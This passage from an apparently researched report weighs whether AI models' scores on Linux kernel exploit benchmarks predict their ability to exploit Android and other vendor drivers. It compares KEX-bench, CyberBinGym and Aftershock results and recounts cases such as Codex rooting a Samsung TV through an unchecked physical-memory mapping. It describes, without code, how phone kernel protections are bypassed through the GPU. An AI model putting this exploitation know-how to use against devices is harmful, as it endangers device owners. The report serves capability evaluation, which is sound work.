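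Researchers can move much of this work off the phone. Qualcomm's *Configure kernel debugger* explains how to stop the kernel at a chosen line of a driver on a development board and examine it from another computer. During their review of Mali, Google and Arm adapted the driver so they could fuzz it in the cloud without a GPU, though they also tested on real Pixels. *Moneta* (2025) tests graphics drivers away from the live device by restoring states captured while the drivers were running on it.

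Language models can help build these substitutes. In *Bridging Kernel Drivers and Virtual Device Models with LLM-Powered Automation*, Wang, Yu and colleagues present DevGen, which uses a model to write a virtual device from a driver's source code. The virtual device imitates only enough of the hardware for the driver to start and run. It is useful for finding a missing length check, but much less useful for a bug that depends on when a real GPU reads a page, because it doesn't reproduce that timing unless someone has written code for it.

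### A kernel exploit on the Galaxy A17

A phone can make even an upstream bug much harder to exploit. Jamf describes four protections that Samsung adds to the kernel. The first two prevent unauthorised changes to page tables and to the records of each process's privileges. The third blocks unapproved programs from carrying out sensitive operations, even if they run as root. The fourth scrambles addresses that the kernel will jump to. The first two rely on a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the kernel with greater rights, so an attacker who controls the kernel can't just turn them off.

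Mobile Hacking Lab ran into these layers when it ported an exploit of a core kernel bug to the Galaxy A17. The bug was the same and only the phone changed, but little of the exploit beyond its first stage carried over.

The original exploit ended by changing the record of its own privileges. On the A17, the hypervisor discarded that change without reporting an error. The team found this out only after more than 20 runs in which everything seemed correct but no privileges changed. The team then had to find a way to make the kernel start a program that was already privileged.

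The new version gained root, but the phone restarted every time. The exploit had left some of the kernel's memory records inconsistent, which the kernel detected during cleanup after the exploit finished. Many Linux systems log such an error and continue, but the A17 restarts. After the team fixed this, the exploit succeeded three times in a row without a restart.

Even then, only about 3% of attempts succeeded, or 13 of 475 by one count. Each attempt took about two minutes, and the team once saw 71 failures in a row. An AI agent that started with the finished exploit and had the two hours allowed in ExploitGym would have roughly an 80% chance of seeing it work at least once. Improving the exploit would be slower still, because a researcher would need about 750 attempts with each version, or more than a day of phone time for each, to tell whether a change had doubled the success rate from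 3% to 6%.

The team avoided much of the waiting by running the phone's real kernel in an emulator on a computer. A test there took about 30 seconds, while restarting the phone and reloading the exploit took 60 to 90. The team found four kinds of crash in the emulator before any of them forced a restart on the phone. The kernel file also described its own data structures, so the team could look up their layout instead of guessing. But the emulator had no Samsung hypervisor, and the team had to switch off the protection of privilege records to make the kernel run, so tests there could not have shown that the phone was discarding the write.

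Differences between phones also add routine work. The 5G version of the A17 has a different chip layout and an older kernel, so attack code written for it did not fit the team's phone. Jin and colleagues show how an exploit can handle such differences by checking which software build the phone has and then using values specific to that build. Compiling those values is tedious but not difficult, and much of it could be automated. Maar avoided such adjustments when reclaiming freed pages, but still had to build a separate chain for each phone maker.

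The A17 port is one case, reported only by its developers. It shows that adapting an upstream exploit to a phone can take a great deal of extra work, but not that driver exploits face the same obstacles. Samsung's protections monitor the processor, but a graphics unit accesses memory directly. On the phones Jamf studied, it could reach the kernel's memory without the hypervisor detecting it. Hu, Tang and colleagues also bypassed Samsung's protections through the graphics unit, on a Galaxy A71 with a Mali driver instead of Qualcomm's.

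A graphics bug may therefore be easier to exploit on a Samsung phone than a core kernel bug. Jamf thinks this is why many of the attack tools it sees use graphics exploits for particular devices instead of general Android vulnerabilities. But Jamf found that editing the privilege record still caused a crash, so the attacker had to get root another way.

Maar and colleagues found four weaknesses in the defences Samsung adds, affecting phones from the cheap Galaxy A04 to the S23 Ultra. SecurityWeek's *Eight-Year-Old Samsung KNOX Flaw Exposed Millions of Galaxy Devices to Kernel Attacks* explains that the use-after-free present in Samsung phones for about eight years involved a component meant to stop unauthorised programs from running.

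### What a model can be given

An evaluator can supply some of the missing knowledge in advance. The rest depends on the particular phone.

| Obstacle | What a model could look up or be given | What may have to be worked out on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics memory | Driver source code, published techniques, analysis tools | Which physical memory the graphics unit can reach |
| Undocumented commands | Graphics standards, suppliers' libraries, code that uses the driver | How the hardware and its firmware respond |
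| Debugging | Development boards, emulators, virtual devices | Timing, and faults that only real hardware produces |
| Phone makers' changes | Descriptions of known protections, data structure layouts | Which operations the protections block or silently discard |

Items can move between the last two columns. Hu, Tang and colleagues learned how the graphics units in several phones were connected to memory partly from device trees, which are files that describe a phone's hardware to the kernel. Google used to publish these files for its Pixels but stopped with Android 16, so a model attacking a newer Pixel might have to get this information from the phone itself.

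Obstacles of the first kind can change how models rank for reasons that have little to do with skill. PhantomMap appeared in February 2026, so a model trained on later data may have learned the technique, while a more skilled model trained on earlier data would have to discover it. An evaluator can largely remove this difference by giving every model the same papers, source code and tools.

Some obstacles on the phone should affect all models about equally. If a protection makes a bug impossible to exploit, every model fails. If a finished exploit works in 3% of attempts because of how the phone arranges its memory, that rate is the same whichever model wrote it. These obstacles lower driver scores without changing how the models rank, although they may push so many scores to zero that the ranking no longer shows.

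Slow testing can change how models rank, because some need more attempts than others. Suppose one model typically needs 300 attempts to perfect an exploit, and another needs 100 because it reasons more carefully between attempts. In a virtual machine, an attempt takes 30 seconds, so six hours allow 720 attempts and both models succeed. On the A17, an attempt takes about two minutes, so six hours allow about 170 and only the second model succeeds. If the first model had scored higher upstream because it knew more heap techniques, the ranking would reverse.

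These numbers are invented, but models do use their time differently, as ExploitGym's six-hour runs showed. Those results don't show how much of the difference depended on a machine that restarts quickly.

Models could also differ in how well they diagnose a failure with little information. On the A17, correct code had no effect, and nothing on the phone showed why. A model that assumed its code was wrong could use up its budget rewriting it. Pu and colleagues' agent sometimes kept to a mistaken explanation even when it had a debugger. In a virtual machine, an agent can at least check its explanation by inspecting the kernel's memory.

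## Does skill hold up when the source code or the platform changes?

Measuring how much a phone's obstacles matter would require scores for the same models on upstream bugs and on phone drivers. The closest controlled studies don't include both, but each tests some of the ways a vendor driver differs from a kernelCTF target. One moves the models from Linux to Windows, several remove the source code, and one keeps upstream bugs but makes the model attack from inside an Android app.

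### The same models on Linux and Windows

KEX-bench comes closest to testing this. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* used it to test 11 configurations, each a model paired with a coding tool that lets it run commands, on 25 Linux kernel tasks and 20 Windows tasks. The Linux tasks resemble kernelCTF in that 12 of the 20 bugs behind them are in networking code and four are in BPF. Of the 20 Windows bugs, 19 are in driver files and one is in the kernel itself. The agents could read the Linux source code, but for Windows they had only the compiled files and a decompiler, which reconstructs approximate source code from a compiled program.

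To complete a task, the agent must achieve an exploit primitive but doesn't need root access. On Linux, this means leaking the kernel's address, redirecting kernel execution, or reading or overwriting a particular heap block, depending on the task. On Windows, it always means writing a given value to a given kernel address. The checker chooses new targets for every run, so copying values from a published exploit doesn't work. Each configuration had two sessions per task, one with a description of the bug and its patch and one with a PoC as well.

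| Model and tool | Linux, no PoC (25) | Windows, no PoC (20) | Linux, with PoC (25) | Windows, with PoC (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 14 | 1 | 23 | 8 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 7 | 0 | 19 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 5 | 1 | 12 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, OpenCode | 4 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Codex | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Haiku 4.5, OpenCode | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
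| GPT-5.4 Mini, OpenCode | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenCode | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, OpenCode | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a PoC, the Linux and Windows scores rise together. The usual measure of this, Pearson's correlation (r), is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear trend. It compares each configuration's distance from the average on Linux (x̄, 7.3 tasks) with its distance from the average on Windows (ȳ, 3 tasks):

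r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²) = 219 / √(610.2 × 104) ≈ 0.87

Treating the 11 configurations as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 0.97. This understates the uncertainty, because Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini each appear twice with different tools. Without a PoC, the correlation is about 0.62, but that figure depends on only three Windows successes.

The results with a PoC are encouraging for rank prediction. In 42 of the 55 possible pairs of configurations, the one with the higher Linux score also did better on Windows. It did worse in two pairs and tied in the other 11.

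Both reversals involve Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, which was second on Linux but solved fewer Windows tasks than GPT-5.4 in Codex and Sonnet 4.6 in OpenCode. Luck could explain both. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 on the Windows tasks five more times, with slightly revised instructions, and it solved between three and six per run, averaging 4.8. That average is about the same as the five tasks Sonnet solved in Claude Code.

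Most of the correlation comes from the gap between strong and weak models. The five configurations that did best on Linux each solved at least five Windows tasks, while the other six solved at most two. General ability alone could produce this gap, since the weaker group consists largely of small models such as Haiku and Gemma. Among the five strongest on Linux, the correlation falls to about 0.53, with a wide 95% interval (−0.66 to 0.96) because there are so few points. The narrower range of scores in this group would also weaken the correlation, even if the skills were closely linked. Linux scores can therefore help distinguish strong models from weak ones, but the data don't show whether those scores can rank the strongest models.

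Linux scores predicted the level of Windows scores poorly. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 92% of the Linux tasks and 40% of the Windows tasks, while GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 24% and 25%, so no single ratio fits both models. The best straight line through the 11 results predicts a Windows score of 0.4 tasks plus 0.36 for each Linux task solved, with a typical error of 1.7 tasks out of 20. That is fairly accurate, but fitting the line required the Windows scores. The line also predicts half as many Windows successes for GPT-5.3-Codex as it achieved.

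The choice of tool mattered much more on Linux than on Windows. With the same instructions and limit on tool calls, Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 Linux tasks in Claude Code and 10 in OpenCode. On Windows, it solved five in Claude Code and six in OpenCode. On the Linux tasks it solved only in Claude Code, it made more attempts in OpenCode but often used up its calls before submitting anything to the final checker. A better tool may therefore raise a model's upstream score without improving its results on another target.

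The results give some support for treating a low Linux score as reassuring about Windows. The six configurations that solved three or fewer Linux tasks with a PoC also did badly on Windows, where five solved nothing. But a configuration that fails 20 tasks in a row could still have a true success rate of nearly 14%.

GPT-5.3-Codex is a small counterexample. Without a PoC, it solved only 3 of 25 Linux tasks, but under the same conditions it solved a Windows task in a media-streaming driver. Only one other Windows task was solved by any configuration without a PoC, and both bugs lead directly to writing kernel memory. As with the Pixel 10 bug, a model with a low upstream score can sometimes exploit a driver flaw that immediately gives strong control.

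### What else changed between the two halves

The benchmark's developers warn against treating the gap between Linux and Windows as an effect of the operating system. The two halves also differ in these respects:

- the primitive the agent must achieve
- access to source code
- the arrangement of virtual machines
- the analysis tools
- the way the checker confirms success
- the limit on tool calls, which is 200 on Linux and 300 on Windows

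No experiment varied these factors one at a time. The developers reran five failed Windows tasks with a limit of 600 calls, and one succeeded, but they also told the agent to persist and restarted it automatically when it stopped. Memorisation may also have influenced the results, because only three of the 40 bugs became public after the documented knowledge cutoff of any of the models.

These differences make predictions of models' absolute performance less accurate, and affect predictions of their ranking less, unless some models depend more than others on source code, a particular debugger or a familiar kind of primitive.

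Much of the drop came from failing to trigger the Windows bug at all. Without a PoC, Opus 4.6 crashed the kernel in 21 of the 25 Linux tasks but in only 5 of the 20 Windows tasks. An evaluator would not have seen this weakness in ExploitGym's kernel scores, because those tasks start from a working trigger.

The Windows drivers are also not a close substitute for phone drivers. Microsoft wrote them, and several handle log files or network sockets rather than hardware. Every task ran in a virtual machine with a debugger available. Phone drivers use the same Linux heap as kernelCTF targets but also involve hardware, which KEX-bench leaves out, so the correlation for phone drivers could be higher or lower than 0.87.

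### Windows patches the models had not seen

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested its models on 21 Windows kernel vulnerabilities from January and February 2026. These came after every model's knowledge cutoff, so the models could not have memorised them. The models received the vulnerable and patched files in compiled form, their function names, decompiled code, a list of the differences and Microsoft's short advisory. Each model had three tries per bug on a virtual machine without internet access. To succeed, it had to get from a low-privilege account to SYSTEM, the Windows equivalent of root.

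The same study included 18 bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine. The agents got the patch for each bug as source code, and the engine ran without the rest of the browser.

| Model | Firefox crashes (18) | Firefox exploits (18) | Windows crashes (21) | Windows exploits (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

The two models ranked in the same order on both targets, and Mythos Preview exploited similar shares of the bugs, 44% on Firefox and 38% on Windows. Both models triggered a larger share of the bugs on Windows, so the lack of source code didn't stop them from finding a flaw when they could compare the old and new files. The targets differ too much for the two percentages to measure the effect of source code. A Firefox exploit only had to run code in the engine, while a Windows exploit had to get past the kernel's defences and take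 over the machine.

The models differed much more in how many Windows exploits they completed than in how many bugs they triggered. Mythos Preview triggered 18 bugs and completed eight exploits, while Opus 4.8 triggered 15 and completed none. Two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, triggered 13 each and also completed none.

Opus 4.8 scored zero, although in several tries it came within one stage of success. It learned the kernel's address and gained the ability to read and write memory at will, but it couldn't combine these into a route to SYSTEM. An evaluator reassured by the zero would have missed how close the model came. KEX-bench counts a controlled write to kernel memory as success, so the same work could have earned Opus 4.8 a positive score there.

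Both money and skill were constraints. Mythos Preview's 18 crashes cost about $2,200 in total, and its eight exploits cost $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each.

The same model's success rate on Linux depended heavily on which bugs it attempted and how much effort it was allowed. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, Mythos Preview chose 40 promising bugs from a set of 100 in the Linux kernel and wrote privilege-escalation exploits for more than half of those 40. In ExploitGym, it exploited 6% of the kernel bugs, with one two-hour attempt at each. Neither figure would have predicted its 38% on Windows well. The first was too high because the model had picked its own targets, and the second was too low, at least partly because of the time limit and the mix of bugs.

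Anthropic also says Mythos Preview wrote privilege-escalation exploits for Linux and other operating systems, and a remote attack on the file server in FreeBSD, a different Unix-like system. These successes show that its skill extends beyond Linux, but they are selected examples, and Anthropic gives no count of failures.

### What a model loses without source code

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of missing source code on a simpler skill than writing exploits, understanding a compiled program. Neither KEX-bench nor the Anthropic study isolates that effect. The researchers gave nine models two small programs to analyse with a professional decompiler. In a second set of runs, the tool returned the original source code instead of decompiled code, and nothing else changed. The researchers scored each written analysis on seven points that a good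 analyst should discover.

With the source code, the average score rose by 0.80 points on one program and by 0.58 on the other. The open-weight models showed a clear gain on the first program. The three closed frontier models showed no statistically significant gain on either, although their average on the first program rose by about one point.

That doesn't prove that strong models can do without source code. GPT-5.5 Pro already scored 6.8 out of 7 on the first program with decompiled code, so source code could barely have raised its score. Each model also had only five runs per condition. The best models can work well from decompiled code on these two small programs, but source code might help more on a large proprietary driver.

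In *MobileCyBench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using attacks on 13 Android apps. Five agents attacked each app through a malicious app on the same phone or, for all but one app, through an ordinary account on its server. In one condition, the agents had only the app's installation package, whose code had been deliberately made hard to read. In the other, they also had the source code. Hidden checks determined whether an attack had broken one of the app's security rules, for example by reading another user's files.

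| Agent | Success without source | Success with source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 40% |
| Opus 5 | 32% | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 28% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16% | 24% |
| **All five** | **28.8%** | **32.8%** |

Overall, the agents succeeded in only five more of the 125 combinations of agent, app and type of attack when they had source code, and no agent overtook another. But the success rate understates how much source code helped, because an agent needed only one vulnerability to succeed against an app. The agents found 17 different vulnerabilities with source code and 12 without it.

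Claude Opus 5 declined to continue in 42% of its runs and Opus 4.8 in 25%, and these refusals may have hidden a benefit from having the source code. All 13 apps are open source, so the models may have seen the code in training even when they weren't given it in the test.

MobileCyBench has no kernel or driver targets. Its attacks exploit faults such as an app that accepts messages from any sender, and they don't involve arranging memory or getting past kernel defences. Its results are evidence of skill at reading packaged code and spotting missing checks. Those skills are relevant to some parts of a phone attack, such as attacking the services between an app and a driver, but hardly to heap exploitation.

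### Reading code and exploiting it

A model can be good at reading compiled code and still be unable to exploit it. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 pairs of compiled programs, one vulnerable and one patched, without source code or a description of the bug. The programs were ordinary software, such as image and document tools, and the main tests left out several common protections.

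| Model | Triggered the bug | Completed an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

Kimi K3 was tested in both CyberBinGym and the study by Doria and colleagues. It did about as well as the best human analysts at understanding the study's two small programs, but in CyberBinGym it triggered 64 bugs and exploited none.

Some of those bugs may not have been exploitable, so Wijayadi and colleagues looked separately at the 22 tasks that at least one agent had exploited. Kimi K3 got no further than a crash on 17 of them, Opus 5 on 13 and GPT-5.6 on two. The models differed in their ability to turn a crash into control, the same stage at which many agents got stuck on Linux. This supports rank prediction, because a model's skill at that stage seems to matter whether or not it can see the source code.

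Removing the source code may widen the gap between models. In CyberBinGym, GPT-5.6 completed more than three times as many exploits as Opus 5, a much wider margin than in ExploitGym, where agents get the source code. But the two tests differ in other ways, so the missing source code is only one possible reason.

Knowing where to look helped more consistently. On 20 of the tasks, GPT-5.6 exploited five with the patched program for comparison and two without it. Public source code gives an attacker much the same kind of help with a phone's drivers, but not with the firmware or the suppliers' own libraries.

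### Upstream bugs from inside an Android app

The November 2026 study *Aftershock*, by Shehada and Qian, changes the platform but keeps the Linux source code. GPT-5.6 Sol used upstream bugs to attack virtual phones running Android 14 to 17. The model had root access to one phone for debugging, but its finished exploit had to work on a fresh phone that the model couldn't inspect.

The researchers started from every Linux kernel vulnerability published between January 2024 and September 2026 and narrowed the list in stages.

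| Stage | Bugs remaining |
|---|---|
| Published Linux kernel vulnerabilities | 10,301 |
| In code that an Android app might reach | 1,233 |
| Might corrupt or leak memory | 612 |
| Present and apparently reachable in an Android kernel | 152 |
| Triggered from an ordinary app | 38 |
| Exploited and verified | 17 |

The platform ruled out most of the bugs before exploitation skill mattered. Of the 114 that the model tried and failed to trigger, more than 60% were blocked by Android's permission rules, and about 20% were in features that the phone's kernel had switched off. A high score on upstream bugs therefore includes many successes that an attacker starting from an app couldn't use. These restrictions reduce the number of usable bugs, but they are weak evidence of how well the model can exploit the rest.

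In at least two cases, the app sandbox seems to have caused the failure. In one, the model's exploit gained root from a developer's command shell, but when the model packaged it as an app, the heap layout changed and the exploit stopped working. In the other, an exploit that relied on a debugging aid to win a race worked from the shell, but the model couldn't make the race reliable from an app. In each case, the kernel and the bug were the same in the shell and the app, so a test in which agents run programs from a shell, as they do in ExploitGym, could overestimate what they can do from an app.

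The successful exploits took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and cost a median of $321. The whole project, including failures and screening, cost about $28,800, or $1,692 per successful exploit. The median time is about seven times ExploitGym's original limit for each task, which is another reason not to compare the success rates directly. Shehada and Qian regard the 17 exploits as a lower bound because most failed runs had reached their spending limit.

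The model was good at adapting working exploits to other kernels. The researchers asked it to move each of the 17 exploits to a newer kernel on the same branch and to a kernel on a neighbouring branch, and all 34 attempts succeeded. The median cost was $12 within the same branch and $33 across branches. One exploit cost $838 to move because the other kernel lacked a scheduler feature that the exploit depended on, and the model had to redesign much of it.

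Results were similar on real phones. The model adapted exploits for nine of the bugs to a Pixel 9 or Pixel 10. It failed in two of the 14 trials, both involving the same bug, whose timing was different on the Pixel 9. Its exploit for GhostLock, the bug that Mobile Hacking Lab struggled to exploit on the Galaxy A17, worked on both Pixels. The Pixels lack Samsung's extra protections, so the trials don't show that the model could have overcome the A17's obstacles.

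Shehada and Qian believe that some of the exploits used two new strategies and three new techniques, including ways around Android's restrictions on what an app can inspect or delay. Published kernelCTF solutions for Linux servers don't need to bypass those restrictions, which suggests that the model was adapting general knowledge to Android.

The study can't test rank prediction because it used only one model. It also has no score for the same 38 bugs on an ordinary Linux machine, so it doesn't show how much Android lowered the success rate.

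All 17 bugs come from upstream code, but a few are close to driver code. At least two are in Binder, the driver that Android apps use to send messages to one another, and one involves the shared code that Linux graphics drivers use to manage memory. The final versions of these three exploits each succeeded in ten out of ten runs on the virtual phones. But Binder doesn't control any hardware, and the graphics exploit began by refilling a small freed heap block, as many kernelCTF exploits do.

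## What have AI systems done against real vendor drivers?

Only one published case seems to show an AI agent gaining root on a real device by exploiting a vendor driver. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, did this on a Samsung television in April 2026, with human help. No published case seems to show an AI system completing an exploit of a phone's graphics driver on its own. The other reports describe a crash that nobody has turned into an exploit, attacks on other parts of phones, and failures.

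Each case's value as evidence depends on what people gave the system, what it did alone, what people corrected, and which obstacles it never faced.

### A Samsung television

Calif ran the television experiment in partnership with OpenAI. *Codex Hacked a Samsung TV* (Phan, 2026) describes the considerable help Codex had at the start. Calif had already broken into the TV's browser, so Codex could run commands with the browser's limited rights. Codex also had the source code for the matching firmware, a second computer for building programs, and a tool to bypass a Samsung defence that blocks unapproved programs. Calif told it the kernel version and which drivers were present.

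The team told Codex to find a way to get root on the TV, through either a driver or a publicly known vulnerability, but did not tell it which bug to use. They also told it to make sure that any bug it chose still existed on the TV and that the browser could reach it. Codex chose a group of drivers for Novatek hardware that any program on the TV could open. In the source code, it found that one of them let a program map a range of physical memory of its choice without checking whether the program was allowed to access it.

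Codex then tested the flaw on the TV, starting with memory that was safe to change. It went on to alter the kernel's record of the browser process's privileges, which gave it root. According to Phan, nobody on the team had suggested altering that record or explained what it was. The TV blocked the usual way of finding its memory layout, so Codex worked out the layout from other information.

The team stepped in several times. In the exchanges Phan quotes, they pointed out a likely fault in Codex's code, corrected it about which machine an address belonged to, and told it to run its own tests instead of asking a human to. Phan thinks Codex would have gone off track without this steering and could not have finished. The quoted corrections concern coding and testing, but Codex chose the driver, flaw and target.

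Codex avoided many of the obstacles that make kernel exploits hard. The bug gave direct access to physical memory, so Codex didn't need to shape the heap or win a race, and CFI was irrelevant. The TV also ran Linux 4.1, which dates from 2015. Project Zero exploited a similar flaw in the Pixel 10's video driver in less than a day.

The last part of the attack would probably have failed on a Samsung phone, because Jamf found that changing the privilege record there crashes the kernel. Codex would have had to find another way to get root, as Mobile Hacking Lab did on the Galaxy A17.

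An anonymous reader claimed in a comment on Calif's blog that the bug was fixed in 2020 and that an update is still available, but gave no evidence. If that is right, the TV was running outdated software, and the case would be less relevant to up-to-date devices. Codex would still have had to find the bug in the source code or recognise it from training.

The experiment supports the argument that a model can exploit some driver bugs without the heap skills that kernelCTF tests. But it doesn't show that a model with a low upstream score can exploit them, because Phan doesn't name the model Codex was running, and OpenAI's models at the time had widely different ExploitGym kernel scores.

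### A PowerVR bug on the Pixel

The second case involves a graphics driver on a current phone, but the result went no further than a crash. Xint, a company that sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, gave its system the compiled PowerVR driver from a Pixel, without source code or function names. Martin (2026), in *Any Android App Can Shut Down the Phone*, reports that the system took less than three hours to find a use-after-free that any app could trigger to turn the phone off. Xint reported the bug to Google on 14 September 2026.

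This is a company's account of its own product. Martin doesn't say how much Xint's staff guided the system, whether the staff or the system produced the crash, or how many false alarms the system raised.

Martin says Xint has not built an exploit. Tim Becker, who runs the team behind the system, thinks an attacker could realistically use the bug to gain higher privileges or read kernel memory. Martin presents this as an expert's assessment and only the crash as established fact.

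The difficulty of the remaining work would depend on what the driver frees too early. Imagination Technologies has listed one PowerVR use-after-free that let an ordinary program read and write physical memory through the GPU, and another that only let a program read memory after the driver had released it. A page-level bug like the first can let the attacker skip most of the heap work, while a bug in a small heap object could require the same skills as a kernelCTF entry. Xint is withholding the details until Google ships a fix, and it is unclear whether Google has done so.

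The finding is better evidence about reading drivers than about exploiting them. Martin estimates that examining such a driver used to take a specialist six weeks. If three hours is now typical, missing source code is a much smaller obstacle to finding driver bugs than it used to be. But the tests on compiled Windows files and CyberBinGym showed that a model can trigger most of the bugs it is given without exploiting any.

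### Phone attacks that avoided vendor drivers

AI systems have also broken phone security without exploiting a vendor driver. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a previously unknown flaw that let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files on several current phones from a major maker.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a concrete goal but no hint about where to look. It listed the apps on the device, examined the system components that handle downloads, media and the clipboard, and reverse-engineered their code to look for a flaw. Irregular mentions no human corrections. Irregular has withheld the technical details, but its description suggests the flaw was in a system component above the kernel, so the model seems to have avoided the kernel's defences altogether.

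The case illustrates a problem with using open-ended tests to measure skill at driver exploits. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the company's tests set a goal and let the model choose how to reach it. This is realistic, since an attacker who wants someone's files has no reason to prefer attacking the kernel. But if a model succeeds by exploiting a carelessly written system service, the result doesn't show how it would have done against the graphics driver.

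GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of the 197 challenges in this evaluation. Irregular's later figures for this model and GPT-6 Astra come from a different set of challenges, and Irregular warns against comparing results across sets or dates, because real systems change and their flaws become public. Some of the challenges require gaining higher privileges on the target, so the successes could include a driver exploit, but Irregular hasn't published a breakdown that would show whether they do. The privilege-escalation exploits that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra could also include one.

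The closest case to a graphics driver exploit comes from Shehada and Qian's study, in which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the memory-management code that Linux graphics drivers share. The researchers gave the model no advice on technique.

Two things weaken this as evidence about vendor drivers. The researchers ran the exploit only on virtual phones, which have no physical graphics unit, and did not include it in their trials on real Pixels. An exploit for the same bug was also public before the experiment. The model couldn't look it up, but could have seen it in training if its training data was recent enough.

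### Attempts that failed

Reports of failures are harder to find than reports of successes, and the older failure reports are out of date. In *Breaking Android with AI* (2025), AI-generated kernel exploits failed on all four Android versions tested, while attacks on badly protected app components worked on all four. GPT-5.6 Sol has since exploited 17 core kernel bugs on Android, so the 2025 result mainly shows how fast the models have improved.

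*The PurrTol* describes a more informative failure, in which a pseudonymous hobbyist, amemefarmer, spent 18 days trying to root a Facebook Portal with help from Anthropic's Claude. The Portal is a discontinued video-calling device with a Qualcomm chip, and the hobbyist wanted to turn it into a cat toy. The hobbyist ran the tests on the device and reported the results to Claude, which analysed them and revised its code. Nobody has independently confirmed the hobbyist's account.

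Claude first worked on a memory error in the Portal's bootloader, the software that starts the kernel. It got code to run there, but after trying seven strategies it concluded that it could not use the error to reach the setting that kept the device locked. It then wrote an exploit for the Portal's outdated browser, and the exploit worked in all four tests. For the last stage, it chose bugs in the core kernel rather than in Qualcomm's drivers.

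Much of that work was wasted. Claude wrote 19 versions of an exploit for one kernel bug before discovering that Facebook had already fixed it. Claude had relied on the Portal's stated patch date, which suggested the bug was still there, instead of checking the compiled kernel. By Claude's own accounting, the mistake used about a fifth of the project's total computation, and a check would have used less than 3% as much. Claude also misread one line of the SELinux policy, decided that a usable route was blocked, and spent a long time looking for alternatives.

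An agent attacking a kernelCTF bug in a benchmark doesn't face this problem, because the evaluator has already confirmed the bug is present. On a commercial device, an attacker has to find out what the manufacturer has quietly changed. Calif told Codex to check thoroughly that any bug it chose still existed on the TV. This may have helped Codex avoid a similar dead end, so part of the difference between the two results may be due to the people giving the instructions.

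Claude eventually identified two core kernel bugs that Facebook had not fixed and began an exploit for one of them, but on day 18 it refused to continue. The hobbyist had estimated the kernel research was 80% complete, but nobody had gained root, and the remaining work could have been the hardest part. The project therefore shows what Claude struggled with, but not whether it could have finished the exploit.

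Another published failure concerns macOS rather than a vendor driver. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) presents an account written by an AI agent running the Chinese model Kimi K3. The agent spent five days trying to exploit a known bug in Apple's kernel. It could write to kernel memory and read some of it, but its attempt to raise its privileges made the system unstable. On the Samsung TV, the same kind of control led directly to root. What an attacker can do with a strong primitive depends on the system's other defences, so a model that can exploit a page-level bug on one device may fail with a similar bug on another.

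### What case reports can show

The Samsung TV experiment shows that AI agents can exploit vendor drivers. Because it is a single success, it doesn't show how often they would succeed, even on similar televisions.

The published accounts rarely give both the number of attempts and the number of successes, so an evaluator usually can't calculate a success rate from them. The accounts of the two cases involving vendor drivers also don't name the underlying model.

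| Case | AI system | Effort reported | Targets tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung TV | Codex, model not named | None | Not stated |
| PowerVR driver | Xint's system, model not named | Three hours to find the bug | Not stated |
| Flaw in several phones | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated for this flaw | 197 challenges of all kinds |
| Facebook Portal | Claude | 18 days | One device |

The missing numbers matter more when teams publish only their successes. Suppose 30 teams each ask a model to exploit one driver. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of at least one published success is 79%. If only two teams try and the model succeeds 50% of the time, the chance is 75%. A reader who sees a single report and doesn't know how many teams tried can't tell whether the model's success rate is 5% or 50%.

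The choice of target introduces another bias, because a team that wants an interesting result will tend to pick a device with old software, an exposed driver or available source code. Irregular similarly argues that one-off discoveries in general depend on the system, timing, tools, operator and luck. Researchers also can't repeat them cleanly, because once a flaw is public, a later model may have learned about it in training.

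Successes can go unpublished too. Xint and Irregular are both withholding details while vendors fix the flaws. Criminals and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to keep working exploits secret. Shehada and Qian note that OpenAI has reported new techniques in its models' Linux kernel exploits without describing them. The lack of a published AI-built graphics driver exploit is therefore weak evidence that no model can write one, especially since the models released in the autumn of 2026 are much stronger than those available in April.

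These cases cannot establish a link between upstream scores and skill at driver exploits. Even if Calif and Xint had named their models, there would be only two results, from different tasks with different tools and different amounts of human help. If a model with a high kernelCTF score exploited a driver, the skills might be linked, or the driver might be so easy that almost any model could exploit it. Distinguishing these explanations would require results from weaker models on the same driver, including failures.

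## What experiment would settle the question?

An evaluator would need to test the same models on upstream bugs and vendor driver bugs, and count failures as well as successes. KEX-bench did something similar with Linux and Windows, but too many other conditions differed between its two halves. A better test would vary four things separately: where the code comes from, whether the bug is heap-level or page-level, whether the model has the source code, and whether the target is a virtual machine or a phone.

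### The design

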